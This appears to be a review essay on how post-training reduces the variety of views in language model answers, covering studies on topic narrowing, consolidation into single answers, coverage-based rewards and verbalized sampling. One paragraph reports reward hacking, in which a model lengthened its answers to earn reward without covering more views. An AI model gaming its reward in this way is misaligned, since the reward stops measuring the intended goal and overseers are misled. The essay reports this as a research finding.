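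Stages of post-training other than preference training can also narrow a model's output. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models that went through the same three stages and finds that the two lines lost diversity at different stages, depending on the training data. It advises developers who value diversity not to fine-tune a model on the output of only one or two other models. It also finds that, in mathematics, much of the lost variety consisted of wrong solutions. Contested questions have no agreed answers, so it is harder for researchers to tell whether a model has lost errors or views.

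### Topics that lose prominence

Researchers have known for several years that preference training reduces variety. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning from human feedback with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalised better to requests unlike their training data, but their output was less diverse. The study measured diversity in general, so its results can't be used to identify which views became rarer.

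In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) examined which topics become less common after post-training. In eight families of open models, they compared each base model with a post-trained version of about the same size and with a larger post-trained one. Each model answered each of 64 versions of a question about climate change 50 times. One version asked for "the best concrete pathway to resolve the climate crisis". GPT-5 mini extracted the key terms from the answers, and the team sorted them into 48 topics.

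Renewable energy appeared far more often in answers from post-trained models than in answers from base models. Nuclear power, social and political approaches, and alternative economic systems appeared less often. In one example, the answer from the base version of Gemma 2 called for transforming society, starting by recognising climate change as a problem of justice, while the post-trained version's answer recommended renewable energy and carbon capture.

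Peter and colleagues write that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear, but their figure of 44.7 is an odds ratio. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20% of its answers (odds of 0.25), an odds ratio of 44.7 would raise that to 92% (odds of 11.2), or 4.6 times as often. The figure also compares a small base model with a large post-trained one, so part of the change may come from model size.

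A second test, on poverty and homelessness, found a similar narrowing. Universal basic income and retraining became more prominent, while pension reform and reform of landlords' practices became less so. By the same conversion, a decline as large as landlord reform's would take a topic from 20% of answers to about 1%. Since basic income is not a cautious proposal, the losses are not clearly concentrated on one political side.

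The word "concrete", which appears in every prompt, may account for some of the shift. Post-trained models follow instructions more closely than base models, so they may be less likely to answer with a call to transform society, which is not very concrete. At least one model also took the word to mean the building material. When the researchers asked it for 15 ideas on "the best concrete approach" to climate sustainability, its list included zero-carbon concrete mixes and a cement substitute.

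Peter and colleagues also tested newer low-cost models from leading developers, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. These models mentioned nuclear power much more often than the older post-trained models did, but they left out alternative economic systems even more consistently. ClimateGPT, a model fine-tuned for climate questions, stayed closest to the base models. The team takes this as support for using many specialised models, though one such model is weak evidence for that.

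The study's most important limit is that every prompt asked for one sentence, and the team cut answers off at 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model that would name ten approaches in a full answer had room for only one or two. The study is good evidence that post-training changes which topics come first, but it can't show whether the other topics would appear in a longer answer.

### One long answer in place of several

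Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the variety missing between answers after post-training now appears within each answer. They compared the base Llama 2 with the post-trained Llama 2 Chat, and included GPT-3.5 Turbo for reference. Each model answered 434 yes–no questions on controversial topics and 50 open questions, such as who is the greatest woman in history. Every question was asked five times.

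The similarity of two answers is the number of word stems that both contain, divided by the number that appear in either. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives length as a multiple of the base model's average.

| Questions | Model | Similarity | Length | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes–no | Llama 2 base | 0.17 | 1 | 2.21 |
| Yes–no | Llama 2 Chat | 0.36 | 11.1 | 4.78 |
| Yes–no | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 2.6 | 4.37 |
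| Open | Llama 2 base | 0.11 | 1 | 3.08 |
| Open | Llama 2 Chat | 0.34 | 3.7 | 4.94 |
| Open | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.36 | 2.4 | 4.90 |

Llama 2 Chat's answers were more alike than the base model's, but also much longer and more helpful. To check whether Llama 2 Chat left out information that the base model gave, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how fully each of its answers covered the content of five answers from the base model. Where coverage was poor, the base model's answers tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly removes irrelevant or low-quality text and gathers the useful information into one response.

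The yes–no questions allowed a more direct test of viewpoints. GPT-4 labelled each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while Llama 2 Chat gave "both" far more often and was more consistent across its five attempts. For example, a base model that says yes three times and no twice has an effective number of stances of 1.96 (the Hill number of order 1), while a post-trained model that gives both sides all five times has an effective number of 1. Variety falls by almost half on this measure, even though each reader of the post-trained model sees both positions instead of one. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, this is a fall in distributional pluralism and a rise in Overton pluralism.

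This benefits someone who asks only once. But the label "both" counts positions, not reasons, so it would miss any religious or legal reasons that appeared in the base model's one-sided answers and that Llama 2 Chat never gave. The helpfulness test has a related weakness, because GPT-4 is also a post-trained model. If post-training favours familiar arguments, GPT-4 may rate an unfamiliar argument as unhelpful and so misclassify the loss of a view as the removal of noise.

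Greater length also can't explain all of the similarity, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the yes–no questions were less than a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's, yet more alike. Lake and colleagues didn't test any post-trained Llama or Mistral model above 7 billion parameters, and they caution that their results don't show how models would handle diverse views in higher-stakes settings.

Another experiment tested whether base models could write like post-trained ones without further training. The prompts included example answers and, in the most successful version, a summary of what the post-trained model had said. On the open questions, the best of the base model's five attempts was about as similar to an answer from Llama 2 Chat (0.33) as that model's own answers were to one another (0.34). This supports the idea that post-training selects from what a base model can already write, although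 the summary supplied much of the content. It doesn't show that the post-trained model can still produce everything it no longer selects.

### How to tell loss from consolidation

To separate the two explanations, a test has to count views within each answer and across many answers. Suppose a reference set contains six views of the death penalty. A base model gives one view per answer and covers all six over 100 answers. One post-trained model gives all six in every answer, while another gives the same two opposing views each time.

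| Model | Views in each answer | Views across 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 6 |
| Post-trained, with consolidation | 6 | 6 |
| Post-trained, with loss | 2 | 2 |

The two post-trained models give more views per answer than the base model, give the same views every time, and would each be labelled "both" on a yes–no question. Only the last column shows that four views have disappeared.

The experiment would therefore need base and post-trained models from the same families, answers of natural length, and a reference set drawn from people. People who hold the missing views, rather than a model judge, should decide whether an answer represents them. Peter and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from the same families, but they limited answers to one sentence. Although Lake and colleagues allowed long answers, they measured variety by counting stances.

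Studies of post-trained models alone suggest that consolidation is at best incomplete. In OvertonBench, a typical model covered about two in five viewpoints in a single answer. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found that models failed to assert between a quarter and a third of the listed arguments in any of 20 short answers. Neither study tested base models, so some of the missing views may have been rare before post-training.

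A view can also disappear from a model's usual answers but still be available on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions that rewarded a single perspective. The training narrowed the models' default answers and also made them less able to take other views when prompted. Both effects appeared with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate model of the ratings. Both also carried over to new topics and free-form answers. The training was deliberately one-sided to isolate the effect, whereas commercial developers combine many goals, so the loss in ordinary assistants may be smaller.

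### Rewarding a model for covering more views

If the reward causes the narrowing, a different reward should reverse it. A reward for even-handedness, like the one Anthropic uses to train Claude, would not be enough, because a model can treat two sides equally by giving one argument for each. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) instead rewards a model for the number of views it covers.

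They first taught small models to list perspectives and then summarise them in prose. In the reinforcement learning stage, a model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The score has three parts:

reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

Coverage depends on the share of a reference set that the listed perspectives match. Uniqueness depends on the share of the listed perspectives that differ from one another. Suppose an answer lists six distinct perspectives, which match three of the five in a reference set. Its 60% coverage adds 1.2 to the reward, and its uniqueness adds the full 0.3. Listing four more distinct perspectives that match none in the set would not lower the reward, because the reward has no equivalent of validity.

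The uniqueness reward still kept answers from getting longer without covering more views. When Fu and colleagues removed it, answers kept growing during training, but coverage on questions with five reference views was no higher (53.9 without the reward, 54.6 with it). They describe the growth as reward hacking, meaning that the model earns points without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

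The table shows results on two tests. In the first, a program estimates, from 0 to 100, how far an answer implies each of the team's own reference views. The second uses questions and opinions from OvertonBench, with a model as the judge. "Prompted" models were instructed to consider several perspectives.

| Model | Own reference views | Adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
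| Qwen3-8B, trained for coverage | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training improved Qwen3-8B on both tests, which is evidence that the reward affects how many views a model offers. The trained model beat GPT-5.4 by 8 points on reference views from the same dataset as its training examples, but scored slightly below it on OvertonBench's questions. So part of its lead on the first test probably comes from learning what counts as a view in that dataset. A language model wrote most of that dataset's reference views and people reviewed them, so they are not a survey of what people think.

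The OvertonBench scores also measure something different from the original benchmark, which measures whether people feel that a whole answer represents them. Fu and colleagues told their judge to check whether an answer includes at least one clear perspective that matches a person's opinion, and not to penalise it for including others. They changed the instruction because the original tends to favour one-sided answers, and they present the result as an adjusted test. The new instruction is closer to measuring only which views an answer covers, but it is easier to satisfy with a list. The trained model's 0.428 is not comparable with the 0.35 to 0.42 that earlier models received from participants' ratings.

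Differences between the prompts make the gain harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues asked their trained models for a "structured comprehensive analysis" and the models' opinions, but asked the prompted models to discuss historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints. The reference views are mostly about values, rights and duties, so a good paragraph on history or technology might match none of them. A fairer comparison would give every model the same request.

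One published sample answer shows how a score can rise faster than the number of views. Asked whether to steal from a corrupt government and return the money to the people it robbed, the trained model lists 13 perspectives, including the rule of law, the right to property, a duty not to steal and a duty to uphold the law. A reader might count these four as one or two objections to theft. Two of the sample summaries also open with almost the same sentence, which describes the perspectives as "each highlighting different values and priorities". The training seems to have increased coverage but also taught the model a new template.

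The scores probably rose both because the answers include more views and because they fit the scoring method better. Researchers could estimate how much each contributed by having people count the distinct reasons in answers from before and after training, without telling them which are which. They could also have people who hold the views in question rate the answers, as the original OvertonBench did. If the judge's scores rose and the human ratings did not, the model would mainly have learned to score well with the judge.

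### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling tries to recover variety without any training. Instead of asking for one answer, the user asks for several, such as five, and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues argue that post-training pushes a model towards the most typical response to any prompt, so a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for a set of jokes with probabilities gets a typical spread of jokes, which should resemble the base model's own.

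On creative writing, verbalized sampling raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the states were close to how often each one appears in a large collection of training text. These results suggest that post-training leaves much of the variety in the model but makes it rare in direct answers.

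Asking for probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request for all possible answers, using simple questions that have many correct ones. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possibilities when asked plainly and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 88.6% and 89.8%. Kim and colleagues also got varied arguments by asking for several essays together, so requesting multiple answers at once may explain most of the benefit.

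A model that can describe a distribution of answers may also fail to follow it when it gives one answer at a time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports this problem and tests a series of prompts meant to correct it. One prompt lists how often the model gave each answer in earlier runs, such as the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, and asks it to match a target distribution. An application could avoid the problem by asking the model for the distribution and then sampling from it with a random number generator.

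If the method works as intended, the stated probabilities for answers to a contested question reflect how common each answer is in the base model's training text, not how many people hold each view or how well the evidence supports it. An argument that is common among carers but rarely written down would get a low probability. The five answers could also be five versions of one argument, and the creative-writing tests don't show how many distinct viewpoints the method would recover.
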